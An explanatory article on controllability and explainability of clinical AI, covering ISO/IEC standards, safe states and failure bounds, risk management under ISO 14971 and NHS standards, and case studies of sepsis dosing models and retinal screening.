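# Controllability of clinical AI: keeping failures within safe limits, and what explanations contribute

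## What controllability means, and how it differs from explainability

Controllability means that a person or another agent outside an AI system can intervene in how it works. Hospitals use AI to read scans, estimate risk, suggest drug doses, run devices and answer patients' messages, and all of these systems sometimes fail. Whether a failure hurts anyone depends partly on what staff or other equipment can do before it affects the patient. Explainability is a separate property, the capacity to give people understandable reasons for an output.

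An invented case shows the difference. A patient in intensive care has septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure that follows a severe infection. A pump delivers noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure (a vasopressor), at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. An AI system that reads the bedside monitor recommends 1.0. Nothing in the patient's condition calls for a tenfold increase, which could push the pressure dangerously high. The screen explains that the recommendation is based on a sharp drop in measured pressure. A nurse who reads this explanation may notice that the pressure sensor is hanging too high on its pole, making the reading falsely low, and reject the dose. But she may be busy at another bed. A control that blocks any large increase until a clinician confirms it will keep the pump at 0.1 whether or not anyone has read the explanation.

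Clinical systems differ in how many human steps lie between the output and the patient. A risk score uses a patient's records to estimate a number, such as the chance of sepsis in the next few hours, and leaves the response to a clinician. An image reader marks or sorts scans. A dose recommender proposes how much of a drug to give, as in the vasopressor case. A closed-loop device, such as an insulin pump that sets its own rate from a glucose sensor, repeatedly measures and acts without a person in between. A language model produces text, which may be a draft for a doctor to edit or a reply that goes straight to a patient.

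*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), an international standard, defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Even the closed-loop insulin pump is not autonomous in this sense, because it runs automatically towards a target that somebody else has set.

### The standard definition of control

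ISO/IEC 22989 also defines controllability, as a property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), adopts this definition. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so the pump's own dose limit can be a controller, but an unauthorised visitor who can reach the pump is not.

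ISO and IEC treat control as external to the AI system. They describe a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it. A dosing model that has learned caution from its training data is a better model, but its caution is not a control, because whatever corrupts the model can also corrupt its caution.

TS 8200 gives two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions so that its state changes. A dosing system whose screen has frozen fails the first condition. If the screen works but the hold button does nothing during a software update, the system fails the second.

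The scope of TS 8200 has four areas, and the vasopressor system gives each of them something to do.

The first is state observability and state transition. A state is a stage of operation, such as "recommending", "waiting for confirmation" or "withdrawn". ISO and IEC recommend that designers choose states that are meaningful for the task, last long enough to test, are visible to qualified people and can be entered through defined operations. They add that a deep learning model may always have unidentified states, because nobody can determine all of its possible outputs in advance. They also note that when a transition fails, a system can return to its original state and try again. That is sensible for a server, but a pump that was already running at the wrong rate would return to that rate.

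The second area is the transfer of control and its cost. In a transfer, one controller releases a set of control points (the switches, functions or signal receivers through which control acts) and another takes them over. The cost includes time, energy, materials and effects on the surroundings. For the nurse, it is the walk to the bed, the minute she needs to work out the right dose, and whatever happens meanwhile to the patient she has just left.

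The third element is the reaction to uncertainty during a transfer. The software may not have registered that the nurse has taken over, or the nurse may not know whether the last change went through before she pressed hold. Under TS 8200, uncertain states count as unsafe.

The fourth area is verification and validation, the testing of whether the controls meet their specification and whether they serve their purpose in use.

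This framework is general, written for any organisation that develops or uses AI, so the hospital and the manufacturer have to decide how many seconds a handover may take in intensive care. ISO/IEC also call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, but oversight requires more than controllability. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists what operators need besides working overrides: awareness of the situation, an interface they can understand, and the authority to make the final decision. That authority matters because a hold button is little help to a junior nurse who expects a reprimand for using it.

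In ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, controllability has a different meaning. It is an estimate, on a scale of four classes, of how likely a driver is to avoid harm by reacting in time (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). A hospital needs controllability in both senses, because the AI definition covers only what the system permits, and a stop button that nobody can reach in time technically satisfies it. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, comes closer to covering both with the term "intervenability", which arc42, a reference site for software architects, reproduces as an operator's ability to intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard.

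### Safe states, fallbacks and failure bounds

An intervention has to bring the system to a safe state, which ISO/IEC defines as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Taken literally, this definition excludes almost everything in intensive care, because every option has some unwanted consequence. A more practical reading is that a safe state is one in which a failed system does no unacceptable harm.

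Being safe is also different from working. In TS 8200's banking example, an AI component wrongly predicts that a borrower will not repay and so blocks a loan. The system has failed, but it has not entered an unsafe state. A system can also be unsafe while working as designed, which is more worrying in medicine. The vasopressor system may be doing exactly what its designers specified, reading the sensor and applying its model, when it recommends 1.0.

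A safe state may require the device to keep running. If an AI-controlled vasopressor pump stopped, the patient's blood pressure could collapse within minutes, so a reasonable safe state is the last rate a clinician confirmed, with a nurse adjusting it by hand from then on. The fallback is the procedure or simpler mode that takes over when the AI stops. In this case it includes the alarm, the person who answers it, and the manual protocol that person follows. It works only while the ward still has people who can titrate a vasopressor without the software.

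A safe failure bound is a stated, checkable limit on how, how often or how badly a system may fail before a control acts. This is a working term, not a standardised one. For the vasopressor system, one bound might be that no rise of more than 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute (again, an illustrative figure) reaches the patient without a clinician's confirmation. Unlike the requirement that "the system shall dose safely", this bound can be tested, because an engineer can send the pump a recommendation of 1.0 and see what happens.

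Functional safety, the engineering discipline that deals with protective functions in machinery, has long ranked such measures. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered adoption of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the order of priority: first an inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for end users. The pump's limit belongs with the guards. An explanation on the nurse's screen is information for a user, so it comes last. The ranking is therefore a reason not to accept a manufacturer's bedside explanation in place of a guard. It is not a reason to reject explanations that help developers find faults before release, because those contribute to the design itself.

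### What counts as an explanation

ISO and IEC have defined explainability twice, in slightly different ways. In ISO/IEC 22989, as the Bureau of Indian Standards report restates it, explainability is the property of expressing the important factors behind a system's results so that humans can understand them. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) puts more emphasis on the audience, stating that explainability "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Under the newer definition, a list of factors that explains a result to an engineer may not explain it to a nurse.

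The 2025 document also distinguishes between explanations that give a rationale and those that give a justification. A rationale identifies what actually affected the system's decision. A justification gives grounds that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not they influenced it. The difference is easy to miss at the bedside. For example, "Pressure is falling and lactate is rising" would justify more noradrenaline in many patients. But if the model in fact reacted to a faulty sensor, this explanation gives the nurse a good argument for a dose that is wrong. The same document allows explanations for end users to favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings.

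Even a true rationale does not necessarily justify a decision. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, describes explainability as answering why a system made its decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one. The Bureau of Indian Standards report also warns that information about a decision process can be clear and coherent but still inaccurate or incomplete.

Explanations can still help a clinician who is able to overrule an AI tool. In one scenario in ISO/IEC's explainability document, a doctor is considering overruling a diagnostic tool because its proposed diagnosis is atypical. Knowing the reasons for the diagnosis could help her decide. But she must already be able to overrule the tool, because explainability does not give her that ability.

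### The Controllable AI proposal

If the two properties are separate, a hospital might ask for one without the other. Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable AI*, propose roughly this. They present controllability as an alternative to "trustworthy AI", the approach in which expert groups in Europe and the United States list characteristics that an AI system ought to have, explainability among them. Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger restated the idea in 2024 in ERCIM News, the magazine of a European research consortium. The first paper calls itself an editorial, offers a starting point for discussion and leaves experiments and case studies to future research. It has to stand on its argument, which runs as follows:

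1. No AI system should be presumed trustworthy.
2. People must therefore have means to detect when a system deviates too far from its target or typical behaviour.
3. When it does, they must be able to recalibrate it or shut it down.
4. Explainability is one method of achieving this control, and no longer a requirement.

Two claims support the first premise. One is that nobody can meet all the demands of trustworthy AI in real conditions, especially with deep learning and with models that keep changing in use. The other is that developers will not give up powerful systems for weaker ones they can explain, because their competitors will not. The paper gives no data for this prediction, which fits medicine poorly because companies there do not decide alone what goes on sale. The paper's own summary of the draft EU AI Act puts medical uses in the high-risk class, with duties of transparency and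 risk management. The premise holds without the prediction, because safety engineers ordinarily presume that a component will fail, and a hospital that does so wrongly loses some money on unneeded safeguards.

The second premise is harder to meet, because detecting a deviation requires a standard to measure it against. The 2023 paper suggests sanity checks, and a second model trained on different data that can supply limits for the first. These catch impossible or extremely unusual outputs, but many dangerous outputs are neither. A dose that is right for most patients in septic shock can be wrong for a particular patient, and a very sick patient may need a dose that looks like an error. Difficult decisions are the ones where the correct dose may not be the typical one. Kieseberg and colleagues offer a comparison with digestion, which few people understand although everyone notices when it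 goes badly wrong. But people notice digestive problems through symptoms, and with a vasopressor the symptom is the patient's blood pressure, which shows the error only after the drug has been given.

On the third premise, recalibration and shutdown both act on the whole system. Recalibration does not help tonight's patient, and shutdown helps only if there is a fallback (the 2024 article does list non-AI alternatives among its techniques). The nurse only wants to reject this dose, correct the sensor and let the system continue. Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) focuses on this kind of intervention, which he defines as a temporary exception. Unlike an emergency stop, it lets the AI resume afterwards. The proposal does not exclude such interventions, since it also allows rules that overrule a single decision, but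 its two main remedies do not include them.

The fourth premise rests mainly on an analogy with people, who often cannot explain their decisions either. A driver who overlooks a car may be unable to say why. The 2023 paper objects that we nonetheless require autonomous driving to be fully explainable, though it cites no rule that demands this. With people, we check whether decisions are more or less correct and act when they are not, and the paper suggests that we should not ask more of machines.

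A surgeon's judgement can be useful even if she cannot put it into words, and the same is true of a model's output. But the analogy leaves out much of what makes unexplained human decisions tolerable in a hospital. A pharmacist who sees an order for a tenfold dose can telephone the doctor, whose answer will often bring out the misplaced decimal point, even though it may be a poor guide to what the doctor was thinking. Doctors also hold licences, and the 2024 article itself mentions that the person at fault faces consequences, which a model cannot. Software used in forty hospitals can also repeat the same mistake in all of them on the same night, which one tired doctor could not do. The analogy therefore supports the view that the lack of an explanation is not enough to bar a system, but it does not show that detection works just as well without one.

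In the best-known line of their 2023 paper, Kieseberg and colleagues wrote that they would not give up 10 percentage points of detection accuracy in a cancer detection system in exchange for explainability. Few patients would disagree with that as worded, but the harm depends on what the 10 points measure. If they are points of sensitivity, the share of cancers that the system finds, then the explainable system misses 100 more of every 1,000 cancers. If they are points of overall accuracy, then in a screening programme with 10,000 people, of whom 50 have cancer, the explainable system makes 1,000 more errors. At most 50 of those can be missed cancers, and the other 950 or more are false alarms, which do a different kind of harm.

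More importantly, the 10 points are hypothetical. The paper doesn't name any two systems that anyone had to choose between in this way. The Bureau of Indian Standards report agrees only that a high level of explainability sometimes comes with lower performance. Developers can also leave an accurate model as it is and add an explanation afterwards, which preserves accuracy but makes the explanation less faithful to how the model works. The comparison also concerns the model alone, while the patient depends on the model and the radiologist together. If the trade-off is real, refusing to give up accuracy for explainability is reasonable, but it doesn't give anyone control over the cancers that the more accurate system still misses.

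### Four combinations

A system can have either property, both or neither.

| | Staff can intervene in time | Staff cannot intervene in time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can understand the reasons | Insulin calculator with a printed formula, a cap and a nurse's confirmation | Points-based risk score that moves patients automatically |
| Staff cannot understand the reasons | Deep-learning image reader that orders a worklist | Language model that replies to patients without review |

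The insulin calculator is an easy case for controllability. It subtracts the target glucose from the measured glucose and divides the difference by a correction factor. For example, a reading of 14, a target of 8 and a factor of 2 give a dose of 3 units. A nurse can check the calculation in her head, and the result has no effect until she confirms it.

Any nurse can also check a risk score that adds up points for pulse, breathing rate and temperature. Suppose the hospital has connected the score to its bed-management software, so that a patient who scores below a threshold loses a monitored bed, and the ward has no way to hold the transfer. This system is explainable but not controllable, because the nurse can see exactly why her patient is being moved but cannot stop the transfer.

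The image reader can be controlled but not explained. A deep neural network sorts the day's chest X-rays by urgency, and no one in the department can say why one film ranks above another. But a radiologist can open any film out of turn, the department can go back to reading in order of arrival, and a rule sends every film to a human within, say, four hours. If the network puts a collapsed lung at the bottom of the list, the rule limits the delay even if nobody knows why it happened.

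The language model is neither controllable nor explainable, although it may appear explainable because it gives fluent reasons when it answers a patient's question about her tablets. Those reasons are also generated text, and are at best a justification in ISO/IEC's sense. No clinician sees the reply before the patient acts on it.

Controllability depends as much on how a model is installed as on the model itself. An opaque vasopressor model connected directly to the pump is hard to control, like the language model. With a dose limit and a working hold button, it becomes controllable, like the image reader, even though it is still opaque. Controllability can also change with the time of day, for example if the only person with authority to override the system leaves at six.

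Herrmann would object to the image reader's place in the table. He considers explainability indispensable because people can intervene only if they can tell how far an intervention is possible and useful, where to apply it and what it will do. His example is a self-parking car about to roll onto the soil around a tree. The driver could take the wheel, but he thinks she should also know whether the car has a dirty camera, lacks a suitable sensor or has misread good data.

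The objection is a strong one, and the nurse with the badly placed pressure sensor faces much the same problem. But much of what Herrmann asks for is information about the system's state: which sensors work, what they read, and what the system can and cannot do. TS 8200 already requires a controllable system to represent its state to the controller. A warning that the pressure signal is unreliable would meet that requirement without explaining how the model weighs its inputs. An explanation of how the model arrived at a dose matters most when every sensor is working properly, the dose is within every limit, and the nurse still has to decide whether to trust it.

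## Turning clinical harms into limits that can be checked

A rule such as "no rise of more than 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute without a clinician's confirmation" is easy to test but hard to choose. Someone has to justify 0.05 rather than 0.2, and decide whether the rule should limit the change in dose or the dose itself. Makers of medical devices settle such questions through risk management, for which the international standard is ISO 14971. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a white paper from the British standards body BSI, describes how manufacturers identify hazards (situations that could lead to harm if nothing controls them), assess the risks, control them where necessary and monitor whether the controls work.

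### From intended use to a control

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) works through most of this process for an AI model that recommends doses of vasopressors and intravenous fluids. The model used reinforcement learning to learn from past patients' records which doses tend to lead to the highest reward, a score based on survival and signs of organ failure.

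1. State the intended use. Here the doctor first writes down a dose, then sees the model's recommendation and then makes the final decision, which a nurse carries out. Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. Jia and colleagues reversed the order so that later trials could measure how much the model changes doctors' minds.
2. List the hazards. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers applied five guide words (omission, commission, early, late, incorrect) to the delivery of vasopressors. The method, called SHARD, descends from one that chemical engineers use on the flows through a plant. The team found six hazards: no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong one, a wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change between two consecutive doses. It skipped "early" because doctors are still studying whether earlier treatment helps.
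3. Trace the path between the AI output and the patient. Working backwards from a sudden change in dose, the team found 19 possible causes. They include a kinked line, a nurse's arithmetic error, data from the wrong patient, and a doctor who accepts a sharp change that the model recommended. Only five of the 19 lie in the model's own design and training. Working forwards, a sharp drop in dose can lead to a stroke, kidney failure or a heart attack, and a sharp rise to very high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm.
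4. Rate severity and probability. The severity scale of the NHS depends on the type of harm and on how many patients suffer it. A severe injury from which one patient should soon recover is "considerable", but the same injury to several patients is "major". Jia and colleagues rated the sudden change in dose as major to considerable.
5. Decide what risk is acceptable. The manufacturer sets its criteria in a risk management plan and compares each risk with them, as Trevino explains in The Auditor, an online magazine. An error that happens to one patient in ten thousand may be acceptable if it causes a brief fall in pressure and unacceptable if it causes a stroke.
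6. Write a limit that someone can measure. It needs a quantity, a threshold, and a rate of crossings that counts as failure. The main requirement in the sepsis study was that "sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice". Jia and colleagues gave "sudden" a number, 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step, but they gave none for "close".
7. Assign a control to the limit, and a person or organisation to the control. Some of the controls in the sepsis study already existed, such as the alarm on the infusion pump and the nurse who goes back to the doctor with a concern. Others were changes to the model, which only its developers could make.

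Probability is the hardest part of a risk to estimate for a new AI system. Engineers usually combine it with severity in a matrix. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, British guidance for military equipment, describes matrices with three to eight bands on each axis. The likelihood bands may be words such as "remote" or figures such as one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 per year. Nobody has such a figure for a dosing model that has never been used on patients. In its guidance on ISO 14971, ISO (2020) gives a separate section to risks whose probability nobody can estimate. A team without a figure can rank hazards by severity alone at first, and then count how often the model makes the dangerous recommendation on old records. That count only estimates the probability of a bad recommendation. The probability of harm also depends on how often the doctor accepts the recommendation and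 how often the nurse and the pump fail to stop it.

### Safe design first, information last

When a risk is too high, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to try safe design first, then protective measures, then information for users. The manufacturer moves to the next option only when the previous one is not feasible or does not reduce the risk enough. Functional safety uses much the same options in the same order. As an example of safe design, BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* gives a single-use device that nobody can reuse, so the hazardous situation cannot occur.

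For a dosing model, safe design could mean removing a dangerous dose from the model's list of options. A warning on the screen, however prominent, counts as information. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, also classifies a pop-up message about two drugs that reinforce each other as information. The message has no effect until somebody reads it and changes the prescription.

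Explanations belong to the same class of safeguard as warnings but are usually weaker, because they accompany good and bad recommendations alike instead of appearing when something may be wrong, as a warning does.

The sepsis study shows how little an explanation can contribute to a particular limit. Jia and colleagues list "interpretability" among the barriers against a sudden change in dose, because it should help the doctor make an informed final decision. They provide a chart of the patient features that matter most overall, taken from a simpler model that they trained to imitate the dosing model. The simpler model predicts only whether the dosing model will recommend a vasopressor, not how much. A doctor facing a jump from nothing to the highest dose could learn from the chart that blood pressure and the SOFA score (a measure of organ failure) generally carry weight, but that is true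 whether or not the dose is right, so it doesn't help the doctor judge the jump.

The chart was more useful to the developers because it gave them some assurance that the model relied mainly on sensible clinical measurements and very little on the patient's sex or earlier admissions.

### Who has to do this in England

ISO 14971 is written mainly for manufacturers, but a hospital can also create a hazard by installing a safe product badly. The English NHS therefore has two standards, and the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* explains how they divide the work. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to manage the system's clinical risks, appoint a clinical safety officer and give the hospital a clinical safety case report. DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess the risks of using the system in its own wards.

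The report matters because a manufacturer can make the hospital responsible for a control. If the vasopressor limit depends on a nurse's confirmation, the hospital has to supply the nurse. Under ISO 14971 alone, the manufacturer can keep its risk file private and disclose only the residual risks, which are those that remain after all the controls are in place.

The two NHS standards do not cover software inside a physical device, such as an insulin pump, or stand-alone medical software that is not part of a health IT system. For example, they cover a vasopressor model inside the hospital's prescribing software, but not the same model built into an infusion pump.

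Their legal force is also changing. The AI and Digital Regulations Service calls them mandatory, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a narrower duty for health and care bodies, to "have regard to" them. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to make compliance mandatory, including for IT suppliers. The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they do not deal adequately with the risks of AI. The focus groups it held in 2025 also found that the standards were not enforced well enough. The consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to the *Clinical Risk Management* entry in NHS England's standards directory. For now, a hospital that installs an AI dosing tool has a general procedure to follow,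 without any AI-specific limits it could copy.

### Hazards without a broken part

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that can arise even when every component works as intended. For example, a doctor may accept a bad recommendation even though the software, screen and pump are all working properly, unlike when a line kinks, which is a component fault. STPA looks for unsafe control actions, meaning decisions or commands that cause harm because someone gives them, fails to give them, gives them at the wrong time, or stops them too soon or too late.

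*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to clinicians who use AI to classify medical images. It starts with four losses to prevent: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, unreliable diagnoses, and clinicians' loss of trust in the system. The last is odd to prevent unconditionally, since clinicians ought to lose trust in a system that keeps making mistakes. The hazards include automation bias, where clinicians accept an automated output without looking for evidence against it, and the opposite tendency to ignore the AI altogether.

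Hagiwara and colleagues next drew a control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback comes back. It includes six responsibilities. The clinician runs the system (R1), asks it for clarification (R2), verifies its output (R3) and makes the final diagnosis (R4). The AI system analyses the data and proposes a diagnosis (R5), and an explanation module gives reasons for it (R6). They applied the STPA guide words to the control actions and identified 12 unsafe ones. For instance, the clinician may not verify the diagnosis properly, or the module may give an unclear or incomplete explanation. They then described 22 ways in which such actions could occur. In one, the clinician misreads a technically correct explanation because they have a different picture of how the system works.

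From this they derived six design guidelines and built them into a prototype screen.

| Guideline | What it should prevent | Feature on the prototype screen |
|---|---|---|
| G1: clear explanations | Misreading the AI's reasons | Structured panels and a short written summary |
| G2: visible status and reliability | Acting on late or doubtful output | Status indicator and confidence score |
| G3: explanations on demand | Incomplete understanding | Buttons for further explanation |
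| G4: calibrated trust | Accepting or rejecting output without thought | Reminders to verify |
| G5: consistent explanations | Confusion between conflicting reasons | Agreement score |
| G6: low mental load | Fatigue and skipped checks | Simple layout with patient details |

The analysis is strong in treating checking the AI as an action that can fail like any other. A conventional list of faults might have recorded "the doctor reviews the result" as a safeguard without considering how that review could fail. But the study is designed to cover only the interaction, and excludes faulty algorithms and bad data. Its constraints are also far from checkable limits. For example, one hazard is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system, and the constraint is simply that the clinician must not do so. To test this, a hospital would need a measurable limit, such as "in a trial with planted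 errors, radiologists accept no more than 5% of the wrong diagnoses" (an invented figure).

The agreement score is the only guideline feature the study tried to measure. Hagiwara and colleagues ran two methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a diagnosis on 40 pictures of moles and melanomas, and calculated how far the highlighted areas overlapped. On a scale from 0 to 1, they treat 0.4 or less as low agreement, a sign that the clinician should look again. The average overlap was only 0.13, with little variation, so the large majority of the images must have fallen below the threshold. In their worked example, a score of 0.363 leads the clinician to review an unusual mole that the AI calls melanoma, although that score is almost three times the test-set average. Because this threshold flags nearly every image, it doesn't help the clinician decide which ones need a closer look.

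Explanations can agree with one another about a wrong diagnosis and disagree about a right one. No clinician has yet tried the prototype in a study, and a sensible first step would be to compare agreement scores with actual diagnostic errors.

### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

Jia and colleagues set a numerical limit for their hazard and tested a model against it. The model chose among five vasopressor dose bands, with medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Noradrenaline doses above 0.5 count as high, and doctors rarely go above 1.0. Moving between the zero band and the top band, in either direction, changes the dose by 0.786, so they set the limit on dose changes at 0.75.

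They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and found the largest single change in dose for each of 2,160 test patients.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with a change above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Retrained model | 170 (8%) |

The original model had been published before anyone checked it for this hazard. It had no direct measure of how far a recommendation departed from the previous dose. Jia and colleagues gave it that information, and then added a penalty to the error that the model tries to minimise in training:

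λ₂ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

V is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and λ₂ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the excess above that. Retraining reduced the number of patients with a sudden change by 77.5%.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the retrained model meets their requirement of being close to clinician practice. But the model's 8% is almost three times the doctors' 3%. Perhaps that is close enough for a model whose recommendations a doctor always reviews, but the requirement has no numerical limit to check it against. If the team had set a limit of 4% of patients before the test, the model would have failed.

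The threshold of 0.75 also misses some large relative increases in dose. If each dose band is represented by its median, a move from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, just inside the limit, although it multiplies the dose almost twentyfold. The patient whose pump was running at 0.1 when the AI recommended 1.0 would move from the 0.135 band to the 0.786 band. That is a change of 0.651, so her tenfold increase would not count as sudden.

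### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, another reinforcement-learning system for the same two treatments. A safety review found that it had no fixed rules to prevent obviously dangerous decisions, according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues therefore used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment.

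The definitions use two pressures, both in millimetres of mercury. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, roughly indicates whether the patient has too little or too much fluid.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Choice that counts as unsafe | Decision points with this condition | Doctors' unsafe choices |
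|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low pressure left untreated | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B: too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C: too little fluid | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| D: too much fluid | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 37.4% |

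Festor and colleagues compared what doctors did with what the AI Clinician would have recommended at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III. The AI made significantly fewer unsafe choices than the doctors did for hazards A, B and D. The difference was not statistically significant for hazard C, which had only 661 decision points. Doctors disagree on where low or high blood pressure begins, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds and found the same pattern. The statistical test treats the decision points as independent, although many come from the same patients, so the significance is probably overstated.

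The team then retrained the system with a new reward. The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The new one also subtracted 30 points, an amount found by trial and error, for every decision that met one of the four definitions.

Over the whole dataset, doctors made 21,489 unsafe choices, the original AI Clinician made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929. Festor and colleagues emphasise the 12% reduction compared with doctors, but the original system had already achieved about half of it. Retraining removed roughly 6% of that system's unsafe choices. The retrained system still made almost 19,000 dose recommendations that its designers consider obviously dangerous. Penalising a choice during training makes the system less likely to recommend it but leaves it available. Under ISO 14971, this is not inherently safe design, because the hazardous situation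 can still occur.

Festor and colleagues also argue that the added safety reduced performance only slightly. The estimated value of the system's choices fell from 99.5 to 90 reward points, compared with 0 for the doctors. Some decline was expected because the new reward includes the penalties. But these figures estimate how patients would have done on treatment they did not receive, and the study did not assess what happened to patients after safe and unsafe choices. They are therefore poor evidence that the loss in performance was small, or that the AI would do better than the doctors.

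Another weakness of old records is that they contain the dose but seldom the reason for it. Doctors left more than half of the dangerously low pressures untreated, and these were unlikely to all be mistakes. Festor and colleagues trained a model to predict the doctors' unsafe choices and used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. For hazard A, the unsafe choices were associated with less organ failure, lower lactate (high lactate is a sign of stress on the organs) and no sedation, so doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Despite efforts to exclude them, the records probably also include some dying patients whose doctors had decided not to treat low pressure. The SHAP explanation helped the people who wrote the limit see that it may have been catching sound decisions along with bad ones.

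Records also cannot show how a doctor would respond to an unsafe recommendation. The team later studied this in a simulated intensive care unit.

### How limits go wrong

A limit can be too loose even when its threshold looks strict. The retrained AI Clinician recommended more low-dose vasopressors than the original. It may have been correcting untreated low blood pressure, as Festor and colleagues suggest, but hazard A only covers patients who receive no vasopressor and almost no fluid. For a patient with a pressure of 50, the smallest possible dose avoids the penalty whether or not it raises the pressure. A better limit would also cover patients whose pressure had not recovered after a set time.

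Tighter limits cause problems for unusual patients. After some brain haemorrhages, the arteries in the brain go into spasm, and doctors use vasopressors to raise blood pressure above normal. Under hazard B this counts as an overdose, so a pump that enforced the limit would block treatment the patient needs. The designers can exclude such patients from the intended use or let a doctor confirm an exception. Excluding them works only if the software has a record of the haemorrhage, and a doctor who has to confirm exceptions every day will soon do it without reading them.

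Limits also tend to follow what is easy to measure. Hazard C relies on central venous pressure, which Festor and colleagues call a poor proxy for the amount of fluid in the body but used because it was the closest measure in the database. They left other dangers for later, such as giving a large amount of fluid quickly to someone with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Those patients may be in more danger from fluids than many who meet the definition of hazard D, but no limit protects them yet.

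Finally, limits that make sense separately can conflict. Suppose a patient is on the top vasopressor band and her arterial pressure rises above 95. Festor and colleagues' limit forbids keeping her there, while Jia and colleagues' limit forbids stopping the drug in one step. Moving her down to the 0.27 band satisfies both. With a dozen limits, no dose may satisfy all of them for some patients. The manufacturer needs to find those combinations and decide what the system should do before they arise in patient care.

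## Detecting cases the system should not answer

Limits on a vasopressor dose restrict what the model can recommend, but for some patients it should not make a recommendation at all, such as a patient who needs unusually high blood pressure because of a brain haemorrhage. If the designers exclude such patients from the intended use, the hospital still needs a way to identify them when they arrive.

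Four checks can be applied to a case: whether the input is complete and of adequate quality, whether it resembles the data used to develop the model, whether the model is certain enough of its answer, and whether a clinician would do better. If a check shows that the system should not answer, the system can abstain, giving no answer, or defer, passing the case to a clinician under a set rule. Abstention alone does not specify who looks at the patient next.

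### Incomplete and poor inputs

The simplest checks need no machine learning. A dosing model that uses weight, blood pressure and lactate should not run on yesterday's lactate result, or on an adult's weight recorded as 7 kg. Many models replace a missing value with an average, which treats an untested patient as a typical one. Plausible errors have to be checked against another source. For example, a pressure sensor hung too high on its pole gives a wrong but believable reading, which software could catch by comparing it with a reading from an arm cuff.

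Image quality varies by degree, so somebody has to choose a threshold, and a strict one can leave many patients without an answer. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using a Google system to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. MIT Technology Review's report on the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, describes what happened. Before the clinics had the system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take ten weeks. The AI could in principle answer in ten minutes, but its designers had set it to reject pictures below a certain quality. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected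 more than a fifth of the images.

Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking and editing pictures, and resented sending away people whose eyes looked healthy to them. Rejecting these images protected the accuracy of the AI's answers, but a patient who never saw the specialist may have been worse off than under the old system, where someone would eventually have looked at her photograph.

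Treating unreadable images as normal would be unsafe. According to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, a study of human readers in an American screening programme, clinics typically refer patients with such images because about half of them have significant eye disease. The share of images called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27% across readers, so experts do not agree on a threshold.

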